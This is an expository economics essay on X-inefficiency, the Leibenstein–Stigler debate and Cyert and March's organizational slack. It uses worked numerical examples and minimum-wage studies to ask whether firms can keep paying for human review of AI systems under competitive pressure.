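# Organizational slack and X-inefficiency: can firms keep costly practices, including human oversight of AI, under competition?

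## How a firm can pay for a practice that its rivals do without

Firms often produce at a higher cost than they have to. One firm can spend noticeably more per unit than another that makes the same product with similar machines and staff, sometimes for years. Economists have two established names for this excess. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Harvey Leibenstein (1966) gave the name "X-inefficiency" to excess cost that does not come from a wrong mix of inputs or outputs. Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how organizations make decisions, used "organizational slack" for the resources a firm has beyond the payments that keep its members and suppliers taking part.

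Many firms that run AI systems also pay people to review, approve, monitor or overrule what those systems do. A common argument is that competition will eliminate these jobs once the AI can do the work more cheaply alone. But if firms bear other costs that they could do without, perhaps they could bear this one too. Judging whether they could requires some basic economics of cost and price, which an example of a single firm with invented numbers can explain.

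### One firm in numbers

A hypothetical firm sells its product for 100 per unit. Its minimum cost, the lowest it could achieve with the inputs and knowledge available to it, is 80 per unit, but its actual cost is 95. Its profit is price less actual cost, or 5 per unit, and its excess cost is actual cost less minimum cost, or 15. The actual and minimum costs include the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, so the firm can stay open with zero profit but not with a lasting loss.

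The gap between the firm's price and its minimum cost is 20. At present, 15 of that is excess cost and 5 goes to the owners. The firm must pay for anything that costs money and earns nothing out of this 20, unless it can widen the gap by raising its price.

Entry, the arrival of new firms in the market, can make it smaller. A newcomer with a cost of 80 could charge 90 and earn 10 on each unit, and at that price the firm in the example would lose 5. In the textbook case of perfect competition, where many small firms sell an identical product and anyone can join them, entry continues until the price falls to 80, and a firm with a cost of 95 cannot survive. So the example assumes that something keeps the price from falling that far. Perhaps a new plant takes years to build, or customers dislike switching suppliers, or the rivals and newcomers also have excess costs.

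### Three ways to find the money

Suppose the firm now adds a practice that costs 3 per unit and brings in nothing. It then has a cost handicap of 3 per unit against an otherwise identical rival without the practice. It can pay for the practice in three ways.

| | Price | Minimum cost | Other excess cost | Cost of the practice | Actual cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the practice | 100 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
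| Lower profit | 100 | 80 | 15 | 3 | 98 | 2 |
| Less of some other excess | 100 | 80 | 12 | 3 | 95 | 5 |
| Higher price, if rivals carry the same cost | 103 | 80 | 15 | 3 | 98 | 5 |

Lower profit is the simplest of these, and in this example it runs out at 5. Owners may also object well before that point.

A firm that pays for a costly practice by cutting other excess ends up with the same cost and profit as before. But the owners could have made the same cut of 3 without adding the practice, and profit would then have been 8. The firm is still spending money that somebody else inside or outside it would like to have.

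A firm's tolerable handicap is the largest cost disadvantage it can carry and stay in business. With the price fixed, it equals the price minus the firm's minimum cost and any other excess cost it keeps. For this firm that is 5 if it trims nothing else and 20 if it trims everything. If new competition brings the price down to 90, the firm has to cut 5 just to break even, and the most it could afford for the practice drops to 10. A tolerable handicap measured in a quiet year may therefore be a poor guide to what the firm can carry in a bad year.

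Real firms tend to mix the three. Hirsch, Kaufman and Zelenska (2013), in *Minimum Wage Channels of Adjustment*, followed 81 fast-food restaurants in Georgia and Alabama while the US federal minimum wage rose from $5.15 to $7.25 an hour between 2007 and 2009. Complying with the law added an estimated 3.9% to the restaurants' total costs, close to the 3 in the example. Other wages and food prices also rose, and in all the cost per unit increased by about 15.4%.

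The restaurants raised the price of their best-selling meal by 10.9%, enough to cover roughly two-thirds of the total cost increase. Managers also expected tighter operations, such as closer work schedules and less wasted food, to offset 23% of the 2009 rise in labour cost. They were forecasting their own results, so that figure may be too hopeful. Some of the rest came out of profit, whose annual growth slowed from 20.0% to 5.9% and then 0.5%, before profit fell by 20% in the 2010 financial year. The owners blamed weak sales in the recession about ten times as much as the minimum wage. One of them closed two restaurants in 2011 and sold the rest in 2013, after three years of losses.

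The sample is small and comes from three franchise owners, and a wage law is an imperfect stand-in for a practice that a firm chooses. Still, it shows the same businesses using all three ways of paying at once. Much depended on the price increase, which Hirsch and colleagues thought was easier because competing restaurants nearby faced the same law.

### A cost that every firm bears

Rivals' costs matter because customers can switch. If only one firm bears the extra cost of 3 and tries to charge 103, its customers can go to a competitor that still charges 100. When every firm bears it, customers can't find a lower price elsewhere, though they can still buy less or do without.

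Economists call the share of a cost increase that ends up in the price "pass-through". *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review by the consultancy RBB Economics for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, starts with the extreme case of perfect competition. If unit costs stay the same however much a firm produces, a cost increase that falls on all firms passes into the price in full, but an increase that falls on only one firm doesn't change the price at all, because that firm's output is too small to affect the market.

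Most markets have fewer firms than that, and there the difference is one of degree. For a cost that the whole industry bears, the review gives this formula:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ(1 + E))

Here θ measures how weak competition is, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. E describes the curvature of demand and is 0 when the demand curve is a straight line. In Cournot competition, a standard model of a market with few sellers, firms selling the same product each choose how much to make, and their total output determines the price. With n similar firms, θ is 1/n. The price depends on the average of all the firms' costs, so a cost increase at one firm affects the price only 1/n as much as the same increase at every firm would.

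For four such firms and a straight demand curve, the formula gives an industry-wide pass-through of 0.8 and a single-firm pass-through of 0.2. If all four firms adopt the practice costing 3, the price rises to 102.4 and the example firm's profit falls from 5 to 4.4 per unit. If it adopts the practice alone, the price rises to 100.6 and its profit falls to 2.6, while each rival earns 0.6 more per unit. If two of the four adopt it, the price rises to 101.2.

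These results apply to markets with identical products. A firm whose product differs from its rivals' can raise its price somewhat without losing all its customers, so it can recover part of a cost that it bears alone. RBB Economics gives the example of two competitors, one of which raises its price by £0.70 when its own cost rises by £1. If both had faced the increase, both would have raised their prices by more than £0.70. The theory also concerns the cost of producing one more unit, which rises if a person checks every order. A yearly audit costs the same however much the firm sells, so it gives the firm less reason to change its price immediately.

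The evidence broadly supports the theory that firms pass on more of a cost when their rivals share it, but is much weaker on how much more. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used the fracking boom to separate cost changes that hit a single US oil refiner from those that hit a region or the whole industry. Pass-through ranged from near zero to complete across these categories. RBB Economics found some support in earlier studies for higher pass-through of industry-wide costs, but no clear answer on how much higher it is.

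The best evidence on what happens to the firms themselves again comes from minimum wages. Rao and Risch (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Minimum Wage?*, matched ten years of US tax returns for independent businesses, their owners and their workers, and used changes in state minimum wages to identify the effects of higher wages. On average, businesses in the most exposed industries covered all of the new labour cost with new revenue, and their owners' profits did not change. But fewer businesses opened, especially less productive ones, which left those industries with about 2% fewer independent firms. A shared cost can therefore leave the average existing firm's profits unchanged and still keep other firms from entering the market.

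A rule that applies to every firm can also raise some firms' costs more than others'. In a model from an earlier draft of Rao and Risch (2024), firms whose costs rise by more than the market price lose margin, and some of them close. If a new rule adds 3 to most firms' cost per unit but 5 to a small firm's, and the price rises by 3, the small firm's margin falls by 2 per unit while most of its rivals' margins stay the same.

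A law that binds every seller and is enforced by inspectors can keep the cost shared and hold the price at 103. A custom among firms is less secure, because once the price is 103, any firm can quietly drop the practice, bring its cost back to 95 and earn 8 instead of 5. The gain equals the full cost of the practice, and it is largest for a firm that drops the practice while the others keep it.

### How competition brings cost down

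Competition lowers cost by three routes, and they do not threaten a costly practice in the same way.

Selection occurs when high-cost firms shrink or close and low-cost firms grow. It can reduce an industry's average cost even if no firm improves. A firm's fate under selection depends on its total cost, regardless of how it spends the money. For example, a firm with the practice might have an actual cost of 90 because it runs everything else tightly, while a rival without the practice has a cost of 95. If the price falls to 93, the rival loses money and the firm with the practice does not. Selection therefore removes the practice reliably only if the firms that have it also have higher total costs.

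Imitation can eliminate a practice without any firm closing or prices changing. Managers notice that a competitor does without the practice, and they drop it too. For this to happen, they have to see the competitor's saving and believe that dropping the practice would work in their own firm. A VoxEU column on productivity lists such transfers of knowledge between firms among the outside influences on a firm's productivity, along with selection and stronger incentives for individual producers.

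Savings can also come from managers trying harder under pressure. Leibenstein asked whether managers would "bestir" themselves to cut costs if their surroundings forced them to, and he thought the savings were likely to be large. In one small example, the restaurant owners in Georgia and Alabama believed that two wage increases had already eliminated the waste, but their managers named further savings when the third arrived. Many of these managers worked 50 to 55 hours a week and had little time for improvements until a jump in costs made them urgent. Hirsch and colleagues could not tell whether the managers were putting in more effort or only moving it from something else.

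Managers under pressure still choose what to cut, so a practice may survive or be cut first, depending on what they value and what they think they can do without. For instance, only 23% of the restaurant managers planned to reduce their workforce, while nearly all planned to save on things like electricity, water and food waste.

Researchers who measure the effects of competition must distinguish these routes, because each leads to lower costs in more competitive markets. Backus (2020) separates selection from a direct effect of competition inside the firm. In a 2014 draft of that paper, the possible sources of the direct effect include closer monitoring of managers, more investment in productivity and useful information from other firms, so the direct effect covers both pressure and imitation.

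### The question for human oversight

If human oversight of AI costs a firm more than it brings in, can that oversight persist under competition, as other excess costs do?

The condition at the start excludes oversight that pays for itself. Suppose reviewers cost 3 per unit and catch mistakes that would have cost the firm 4 in refunds and repairs. Actual cost then falls from 95 to 94 and profit rises to 6. Such oversight needs no slack, and competition favours it because a rival without reviewers has higher costs and a reason to hire some. The same goes for oversight that customers will pay extra for, or that a firm needs in order to keep a licence or an insurance policy. If the reviewers save only 2, the firm has to cover the remaining 1, which is its cost handicap.

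Only the gain to the firm counts here. Oversight may prevent harm to people who are neither its customers nor its owners, and so be well worth having for society, yet still lose the firm money. Slack might matter most in such cases, because the firm has no commercial reason to pay for the oversight.

Even the firm's own gain can be hard to see. The firm pays reviewers every month, while the accident they prevent might have happened once in ten years. In the other nine years, the accounts would show a cost of 3 and no benefit, so a manager looking for savings could easily conclude that the oversight doesn't pay for itself when it does.

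## X-inefficiency: Leibenstein's theory and Stigler's objection

The firm in the example had excess costs of 15 per unit before it hired any reviewers. Economic theory in the 1960s could not easily explain this excess, because it assumed that every firm bought and used its inputs efficiently. Economists who wanted to measure waste therefore looked for it in markets. They estimated allocative inefficiency, the loss that arises when monopoly or tariffs distort prices and resources go to the wrong uses. Leibenstein began his 1966 article by collecting those estimates, nearly all of which were tiny.

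### Small losses in markets, large savings inside firms

One study estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07% of national output in 1929, and another estimated it at 0.01% in 1954. Estimates of the loss from tariffs in Western Europe ranged from 0.05% to an upper limit of 1%. Only a calculation for Chile gave a large figure, 9% to 15%, and it used deliberately extreme assumptions and no data.

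The figures are so small because monopoly pricing causes a net loss only on the sales it prevents. Suppose a monopoly raises its price to 20% above cost and its customers buy 30% less. Those who still buy pay more, but the monopolist receives the extra money, so the country as a whole is no poorer for it. The missing buyers would have paid between cost and 20% above it, so the average loss on a missing sale is about 10%. With 30% of sales missing, the loss is 3% of the industry's sales, and if monopolies produced half of national output, the country would lose 1.5%. Leibenstein thought these assumptions far too high. Estimates at the time put monopoly prices only about 8% above competitive ones, which reduces the loss to about 0.24% if the fall in purchases shrinks in proportion.

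A firm's excess costs are a loss on every unit it makes. If a third of a country's industries faced little competition and their costs were 0.3% higher because of it, the country would lose 0.1% of its output, which is as much as many estimates of the loss from monopoly and tariffs. Leibenstein therefore had to show only a very small amount of waste to make his case, and he found reports of much more.

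Many of Leibenstein's examples came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, which had sent teams of advisers to factories in Asia. The teams rearranged machines, changed work methods, reduced waste and tied pay to results. As far as he could tell, they did this without new capital.

| Operation | Country | Rise in output per worker | Labour saved per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
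| Moulding railway brake shoes | Burma | 100% | 50% |
| Refrigerator assembly | Israel | 75% | 43% |
| Saucepan polishing | Thailand | 50% | 33% |
| Printing | Indonesia | 30% | 23% |
| Furniture making | Malaya | 10% | 9% |
| Cigarette making | Thailand | 5% | 5% |

Leibenstein's full list has 26 single figures for labour savings, of which 16 are above 25%, and a range of 5% to 71% for seven Indian textile mills. He called the listed savings reductions in unit cost, but they cover only labour and, in many cases, plant and equipment, with no column for materials. Most of the labour savings restate the rise in output per worker: if workers make twice as much, each unit takes half the labour. Where wages are a fifth of a firm's costs and nothing else changes, halving the labour per unit reduces total cost by 10%. Several entries also describe only a single operation in a factory.

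Even a fraction of these savings would far exceed 0.07%. It is less clear whether they were typical. "Representativeness has not been established," Leibenstein wrote, though he saw no sign in the reports that the teams had sought out the worst cases. In Britain, a richer country, a study of 600 consulting jobs found that productivity rose by 53% on average and that the firms earned a return of about 200% on the consultants' fees. But these jobs may not have been typical either, since they had measurable results and the firms' managers had agreed to let the consultants in.

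Some of the gains may have come from new knowledge, which would make them progress rather than the removal of waste. Leibenstein had a partial answer. ILO teams that returned to demonstration projects in India and Pakistan after a year or more found that some firms had gone back to their old, less productive methods. Other managers had kept a successful method in one part of a plant but never extended it to the rest. These managers had all seen the new methods work in their own factories, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Leibenstein concluded that they lacked motivation.

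In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Leibenstein (1982) looked back on his X-efficiency article and recalled managers who never introduced improvements that were "apparently costless". The improvements may have been costless only to the advisers, since a consultant who leaves after a few months doesn't have to keep the workforce to a new routine for years.

### Why the same inputs can give different output

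In standard theory, a production function gives the output a firm gets from any combination of labour, machinery and materials. Leibenstein thought that inputs determine output less strictly than this, and he gave four reasons.

Labour contracts are incomplete. A firm can hire a person for 40 hours a week at an agreed wage, but the contract can't specify how fast or carefully that person will work, or how much initiative they will show. These depend on custom, authority and the worker's own judgement. Firms also can't buy everything they need in a market. A capable manager may not be for hire, or a firm may fail to recognize one, and in poorer countries a loan might depend on family connections.

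Managers also know only part of the production function. They know roughly what their present methods yield but not what other methods would yield, and much of their knowledge stays vague until something forces them to work it out.

Leibenstein's remaining reason was that interdependence and uncertainty lead competing firms to cooperate tacitly in some respects and to imitate one another's techniques. A firm that copies its industry's usual way of working will also copy the waste in it. And if it expects its rivals not to compete hard, it has less reason to look for savings.

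Leibenstein said little in 1966 about the psychology behind X-inefficiency, and he spent much of the following decade developing it. His chapter in *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium*, edited by Rizzo (1979), starts with individuals and their freedom over their own effort. Within the limits the firm enforces, each person chooses which activities to do, how fast, how well and in what order. Leibenstein used the term "effort position" for the range of behaviour a person settles into. Sen (2006), in *Unlocking an organisation's potential*, describes people finding their effort positions by trial and error and then keeping to them out of habit.

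Changing how they work is unpleasant for people, and they don't change if the gain is smaller than the discomfort. For example, a new filing routine might save a clerk trouble worth 4 to her, while the upheaval of switching feels as bad as losing 5. She keeps the old routine. If her employer adds a bonus of 3, the gain is 7 and she switches. Leibenstein called the range within which people don't respond the "inert area". Because of it, a small increase in pressure may have no effect.

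Leibenstein thought that how closely people attend to costs and missed opportunities depends on their personality and the pressure around them. Marginal Revolution's *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021) quotes him as saying that most people compromise between what they would like to do and what they feel they ought to do. Pressure from management makes people more attentive, so they put in more effort and unit cost falls. Management sets that pressure according to the costs it sees and the competition it faces. Sen notes that pressure has limits, because workers who feel pushed too hard may stop cooperating.

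Leibenstein also thought that coordination decays unless managers keep working at it. When people find that nobody enforces a rule any more, they drift towards what suits them. He called this organizational entropy, and it could explain the factories that went back to their old methods.

Inertia can explain why a firm keeps an old method, and entropy can explain why it abandons a new one. Unless researchers can measure these forces in advance, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the theory.

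### How a whole industry can stay above minimum cost

Even if people behave this way, one might expect competition to punish the firms that employ them. Leibenstein's 1966 article includes a model in which it doesn't, because each firm takes its cue from the others. Managers look at the industry's average unit cost in the last period. If it was high, they feel little pressure and their own cost stays high. If it fell, they search for savings. Leibenstein drew the relation as a curve, but a straight line with invented numbers works in the same way:

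firm's cost in this period = 40 + 0.5 × C

Here C is the industry's average cost in the last period. Every firm could produce at a minimum cost of 60.

If the average starts at 100, firms bring their costs down to 90, then 85, then 82.5, approaching 80. If it starts at 70, costs rise to 75, then 77.5, and again approach 80. At 80 the formula gives 40 + 40 = 80, so no firm is under pressure from the others to change, and the whole industry stays 20 above its minimum cost.

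Firms' reactions to each other's costs also magnify changes. If a better technique lowers every firm's cost by 4 at any given level of C, the average falls by 8, to 72, because each firm's saving puts pressure on the rest. Likewise, a practice that costs every firm 3 raises the average by 6, with the other 3 coming from firms relaxing as their rivals' costs rise.

This result is suspect because it depends on the assumption that managers respond only to their rivals' costs. The restaurant managers in Georgia and Alabama looked for savings when a wage law raised costs for everyone. Leibenstein wrote that adversity, like competition, pushes firms to cut costs, but his model does not include adversity as a separate factor.

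Some firms in the model can minimize cost regardless of what the others do. Suppose that firms with half of the industry's output always produce at 60. The average then has to satisfy

C = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (40 + 0.5 × C)

which gives C = 66.7, and the other firms settle at 40 + 33.3 = 73.3. Different shares give different results:

| Share of output from firms that always produce at 60 | Industry average | Cost at the other firms |
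|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| One quarter | 72 | 76 |
| Half | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Three quarters | 62.9 | 71.4 |
| Almost all | about 60 | about 70 |

Efficient firms therefore pull the others down, but never below 70.

The high-cost firms survive in this calculation because it holds the shares fixed. For a firm with a cost of 73.3 to stay open, the price has to be at least 73.3. At that price the low-cost firms earn at least 13.3 on every unit, so they have a reason to sell more. If several of them can expand without limit at a cost of 60 and compete with each other, the price falls towards 60, and all the firms with costs of 70 or more lose money and close. The industry's excess cost then disappears even if no manager changes a habit. If only one efficient firm can expand, it doesn't have to cut its price to near 60. It can charge just under 70, take the market and earn almost 10 on every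 unit.

In Leibenstein's model, an efficient firm can't expand to take over the market, because each firm is too small to affect the others and its unit cost is lowest only over a certain range of output. High-cost firms do close when the industry's average cost falls, and new firms enter when the price is high enough. The limit on growth is plausible if low costs depend on, say, one gifted manager who can't run ten factories, but much less plausible if they depend on software that the firm can copy for free.

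### Stigler's objection

George Stigler, a leading price theorist and later a Nobel laureate, replied in 1976 with *The Xistence of X-Efficiency*. He didn't dispute that similar firms have different costs. He denied that "waste" was a useful name for the difference. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People choose what they most prefer from the options open to them. In economists' terms they maximize utility, and output is only one of the things that give them utility.
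2. A person who produces less than he could is therefore getting something else in exchange, such as leisure or a friendlier workplace.
3. When two producers seem to use the same inputs and get different output, they differ in some input that the observer has not measured, such as knowledge or the quality of management.
4. Knowledge and supervision cost money, so a firm that falls short of the best known method may be saving more than it loses.
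5. Only error is left, for instance a plan based on a wrong forecast, and economists have no theory of error with which to explain it.

*Waste* (Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, 2023), a critical paper from construction management, quotes Stigler's example of two farmers with different productivity. In standard theory, each farmer produces as much as he can with what he has, and the more productive one has more to work with. The economist's job is to find the input responsible and credit the difference to it, which gives the input's owner a reason to use it well. Stigler called dropping the assumption that people maximize a "methodological leap into the unknown" and saw no reason to do it.

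The objection somewhat weakens Leibenstein's evidence. He mentioned two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart, one of which had nearly twice the labour productivity of the other for many years. New managers then began to improve the less productive refinery with the same workforce. Stigler could count the new managers as a better input. In the ILO cases, the figures include the labour and equipment saved but not the strain on workers or the time managers spent keeping the new system going. If the strain and the managers' time offset the savings, the firms were right to go back to their old methods.

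No fact about a firm could refute Stigler's starting point, because whatever a manager does, one can say that he must have preferred it. Rizzo, in his introduction to the 1979 volume, points out the same problem in economic studies of law. If economists treat every state of affairs as the best available under its constraints, everything is efficient by definition. *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency*, a paper on how to measure efficiency, calls it an "easy escape route" to claim that an observer has merely overlooked what people are maximizing. Stigler's account becomes testable only when someone names the hidden benefit or input and shows that it is large enough to explain the gap.

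Koskela and colleagues add that Stigler looks for waste only in decisions. A firm can make a sound decision and still lose time and materials carrying it out, for example because its production process varies unpredictably. Stigler could answer that some variation is a cost of the technology, but the firm may still be able to reduce it cheaply, and its managers can find out only by examining the process.

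### Leibenstein's reply

Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, read Stigler as arguing mainly that X-inefficiency is really ignorance and mistakes, and that firms do minimize their costs even when they choose different techniques in similar circumstances. Leibenstein replied that the excess costs come from incomplete contracts, people's freedom to choose how hard they work, and non-maximizing behaviour, rather than from missing information or errors.

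Leibenstein and Stigler disagree mainly about behaviour that doesn't maximize at all, which is the hardest part of Leibenstein's theory to observe. Incomplete contracts and freedom over effort are compatible with Stigler's view, since a worker who maximizes utility, earns a fixed wage and has no supervisor nearby will take it easy. Leibenstein himself concluded in 1966 that people under light competition choose less pressure and better personal relations over greater effort, which is the sort of exchange Stigler had in mind. Non-maximizing behaviour was also the part of the theory that economists liked least. Leibenstein recalled in 1982 that his first article had been easy to publish, while referees often resisted the later ones that gave up the assumption of maximizing.

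### A worker who takes it easy

Suppose a warehouse worker packs 40 boxes an hour for an hourly wage of 20, while workers at a rival warehouse pack 50. Labour costs the first warehouse 0.50 per box, and whether that is a handicap depends on the rival's wage.

If workers will pack 50 boxes an hour only for a wage of 25, the rival's labour cost is also 0.50 per box. The slower worker accepts a lower wage in exchange for an easier day, and his employer loses nothing. This case fits Stigler's objection best. If the rival gets 50 boxes an hour for a wage of 20, its cost is 0.40, and the first firm pays 0.10 more per box. Stigler would then ask why the firm tolerates the extra cost. Perhaps the supervision needed to speed up the worker would cost more than 0.10 per box, so it is cheaper to leave him alone.

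Leibenstein would allow that the worker may instead have drifted into his pace years ago and might be just as content packing 45. In that case the firm could save money without making anybody worse off, and an unmeasured benefit can't explain why it hasn't.

An experiment could help separate these accounts. The firm would push the pace up for a few months and then stop pushing. A worker who stays at 45 without extra pay or pressure probably never valued the slower pace much. If he returns to 40, he may prefer an easy day, though Leibenstein could also call that entropy. The studies Leibenstein collected don't settle the matter. When British firms tied pay to output, output per worker rose by 7.5% to 291%, depending on the operation, and the increases lasted throughout the research. But the extra pay lasted too, so the workers evidently could have worked harder before, but it took more money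 to get them to do it.

### A manager who avoids conflict

Suppose a manager knows that merging two departments would save 3 per unit on a million units a year. The merger would also mean a year of quarrels with colleagues he likes, so he keeps the departments separate.

He has done what suits him, as Stigler would expect. But the owners lose 3 million a year so that he can have peace and quiet, and he would hardly have given up even 100,000 in salary to get it. The two amounts are so far apart because his decisions affect the productivity of everyone under him, as Leibenstein pointed out in 1966, while the comfort is mostly his own. If the owners knew about the merger, they could offer him a 200,000 bonus to carry it out, and both sides would gain.

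Stigler's remaining answer is that the owners don't know about the saving, and that finding out would cost them something. This may well be true, and an outsider might also overestimate the saving. But this answer explains the gap by a conflict of interest between owners and managers and the cost of checking what managers do, rather than by the manager's gain.

*What is X efficiency?* (2016), a short article for economics students, takes a similar view. It argues that Stigler was right to consider information and incentives before blaming waste, but that this requires a theory of what happens inside firms, and the price theory he was defending had none.

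### How later economists judged the exchange

Stigler won the argument in the profession, at least for a time. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, attributes Stigler's rhetorical success to "brilliance and bluster", and considers Leibenstein's reply well reasoned and his work unfairly neglected. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, finds that the two men talked largely at cross purposes because they couldn't agree on definitions. For example, both could accept that the warehouse worker packs 40 boxes an hour and could pack more, but they would still disagree about whether to call this inefficient.

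Roger Frantz, an economist whom Leibenstein had asked in 1982 to survey the research, thought Perelman had given the evidence too little weight. In *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz* (2012), he counted 37 studies up to 1986 with results that fitted the theory, 55 from 1987 to 1996, and more than 100 from 1997 to 2011. He conceded that someone firmly committed to standard theory could explain them all away.

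*Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018) describes how studies of X-efficiency usually work. Researchers estimate a frontier, the most that a firm could produce from given inputs, and measure how far each firm falls short of it. The average shortfall is about 20%. Researchers then check whether firms move closer to the frontier when a change such as deregulation strengthens competition, and if so, they count this as evidence for Leibenstein's theory. They rarely test his psychological explanation directly.

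Stigler's account leads to the same prediction, because people who maximize utility will put in more effort when competition makes them more likely to lose their jobs for taking it easy. So the studies support the claim that firms can cut costs under pressure, but most of them can't show why the firms hadn't done so earlier. Frantz also argues that X-inefficiency could not occur if employees were fully rational. That goes too far, because a fully rational worker on a fixed wage has an incentive to slow down when nobody is watching.

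A more recent essay, *Why do firms choose to be inefficient?*, defends Leibenstein on different grounds. It suggests that managers can learn easily from nearby firms but only with great difficulty from distant ones, and that extra money matters less to them the more they already have. Stigler could have accepted both points, so much of what Leibenstein noticed about firms may hold even if his psychological theory is wrong.

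### What the dispute changes for survival

Market selection depends on a firm's total cost, so a given cost disadvantage harms the firm equally whether it comes from leisure, ignorance or habit, and regardless of what economists call it.

But Stigler's question about unmeasured inputs matters, because answering it can show that an apparent handicap isn't one. Suppose a farmer grows wheat for 60 a tonne on good soil, while his neighbour on poor soil needs 73. If the good land would bring in 13 a tonne more in rent, the first farmer gives up that rent by farming it himself. His full cost is also 73, so he has no reason to sell for less. The same could be true of the low-cost firms in Leibenstein's model. If their advantage of 13.3 comes from exceptional managers, who must be paid 13.3 more per unit to stay, their costs are no lower than anyone else's. But if it comes from a method they can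 repeat in new plants, the other firms are in danger.

Leibenstein's theory bears on how a costly practice ends. Managers who value a practice can protect it by cutting something else. A practice that continues only out of habit has no such defenders, but it may survive many chances to save a little by dropping it. Suppose a firm pays people to check every contract that an AI system drafts, mainly because it always has. A possible saving of 1 per unit might not be enough to make anyone reconsider. A saving of 5 per unit, or a bad year, might be enough, and the firm could then drop the whole practice at once, even after ten years with little sign that it would.

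## Organizational slack: what Cyert and March meant and what slack does

Leibenstein began with the output that a firm fails to produce, whereas Cyert and March began with the money it pays out and asked who receives it and why. They worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology alongside Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, describes their shared complaint that economics paid too little attention to the limits on people's thinking and to the institutions they work in. Cyert and March set out their alternative in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which made "organizational slack" a standard term.

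### A coalition that bargains

Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition whose members include managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and tax collectors. They took part of this idea from Chester Barnard, whose 1938 book on executives treated an organization as an exchange in which each person contributes something and stays only while the return seems good enough.

These members want different things. A sales department may want a wide range of products, while the factory would rather make long runs of a few. Shareholders want dividends and workers want secure jobs. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Cyert and March: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." An executive therefore has to act as a broker and gather enough support for a plan.

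Money alone can't settle these conflicts, because many of them are about what the firm should do. Executives often gain support by making promises about policy instead. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields, such as strategy, over others, such as finance. Such a promise is hard to take back, since the people who accepted it may withdraw their support.

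The bargaining leaves much conflict unresolved, and firms cope with it by treating their goals as targets to reach rather than quantities to maximize. Simon called this "satisficing". A firm with a profit target of 5 per unit that earns 5 doesn't keep looking for ways to earn 8. The firm raises or lowers its target in response to past results, but as long as it meets the target, nobody has a strong reason to look for every possible saving.

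### What counts as slack

Cyert and March define slack as the difference between a firm's total resources and the payments needed to keep its coalition together. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, lists their examples. Shareholders may receive higher dividends than are needed to keep them, and customers may pay lower prices than they would accept. Workers may earn more than they need to stay, and executives may receive perks. Departments may grow without bringing in matching revenue. Cyert and March thought that almost everyone in an organization receives some slack at some time.

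The firm in the earlier example has a price of 100 and a minimum cost of 80. If 80 is also enough to keep every member, its slack is 20. The owners' profit of 5 is part of that slack because they would stay without it. The other 15 is excess cost, which counts as slack to the extent that members receive it as payment beyond what they need to stay.

A firm's accounts don't show its necessary payments. A worker who earns 25 an hour might stay for 22, but the firm would have to cut her pay to find out, and her threat to leave might be a bluff. It is also unclear what a firm's total resources are. If the firm charges 100 but could charge 103 without losing customers, its customers receive a slack payment of 3 that the firm never collects. Sigerstad points out that Cyert and March left open whether resources means what the firm has or what it could get.

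### Good years and bad years

Slack builds up because people's demands take time to catch up with a firm's fortunes. Suppose trade improves and the example firm's slack rises from 20 to 30 per unit. The members have not yet learned to ask for the extra 10, but because the firm has more money, managers agree to requests they would have refused a year earlier, such as another assistant, a generous pay rise or a supplier's price increase. By the end of the year, most of the gain has gone into costs, and profit has risen only slightly.

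Then business declines and slack falls to 10. The members bargain again, and most of the cuts come out of the excess payments. The table gives an invented example in which payments to staff, managers and suppliers absorb four-fifths of every change.

| Per unit | Normal year | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total slack | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Paid to staff, managers and suppliers | 15 | 23 | 7 |
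| Left to the owners as profit | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Profit if the other payments had stayed at 15 | 5 | 15 | −5 |

With the adjustment, profit falls from 7 to 3 instead of from 15 to −5. Cyert and March thought this steadies a firm in two ways. In good years, slack absorbs money that would otherwise raise everyone's expectations, and in bad years it is an emergency reserve that keeps the firm near its targets. Owners used to a profit of 15 would be 20 short in the bad year, while owners used to 7 are only 4 short.

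How well this works depends on how quickly a firm can stop the payments. It can cancel next year's conference, but it can't easily recover the money it spent on a grand head office. The cuts also don't simply reverse the earlier increases. In a 1959 article, Cyert and March wrote that the demands that grew most in good times don't necessarily shrink most in bad times, because the outcome depends on a new round of bargaining. A long-standing practice can therefore lose out to a newer one with stronger supporters.

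Sigerstad tested whether slack follows business conditions, using data on carmakers and their suppliers, and found that conditions explained little. The best predictor of what a firm did with its slack was what it had done with it before, and some firms added slack in poor conditions or reduced it in good ones. This can be sensible. He mentions one organization that hired staff in lean times because it feared it wouldn't find them when business recovered.

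These results weaken the simple account in which firms build up slack in good years and draw it down in bad ones. But they come from one industry, whose firms were generally growing, so they provide less evidence about what happens when a firm faces heavy losses. Past slack may also predict present slack simply because warehouses and permanent staff last for years.

Sigerstad also noticed that inventories fell at the carmakers while they grew at the suppliers. This matters for measurement because a carmaker that makes its suppliers hold the spare parts looks leaner, but the parts are still being stored, and the carmaker may pay for that through the price its suppliers charge.

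### Search after a missed target

When a firm misses a target, it begins what Cyert and March called problemistic search, a search for the solution to a particular problem. People look first near the symptom and at options close to their current way of working. For example, the sales department deals with low sales, and the factory deals with faulty products. The search ends when the target is within reach again. Suppose the owners in the example still want a profit of 5 in the bad year and get 3. The firm looks for a saving of 2 and then stops, even though it is paying out another 5 that it could in principle recover.

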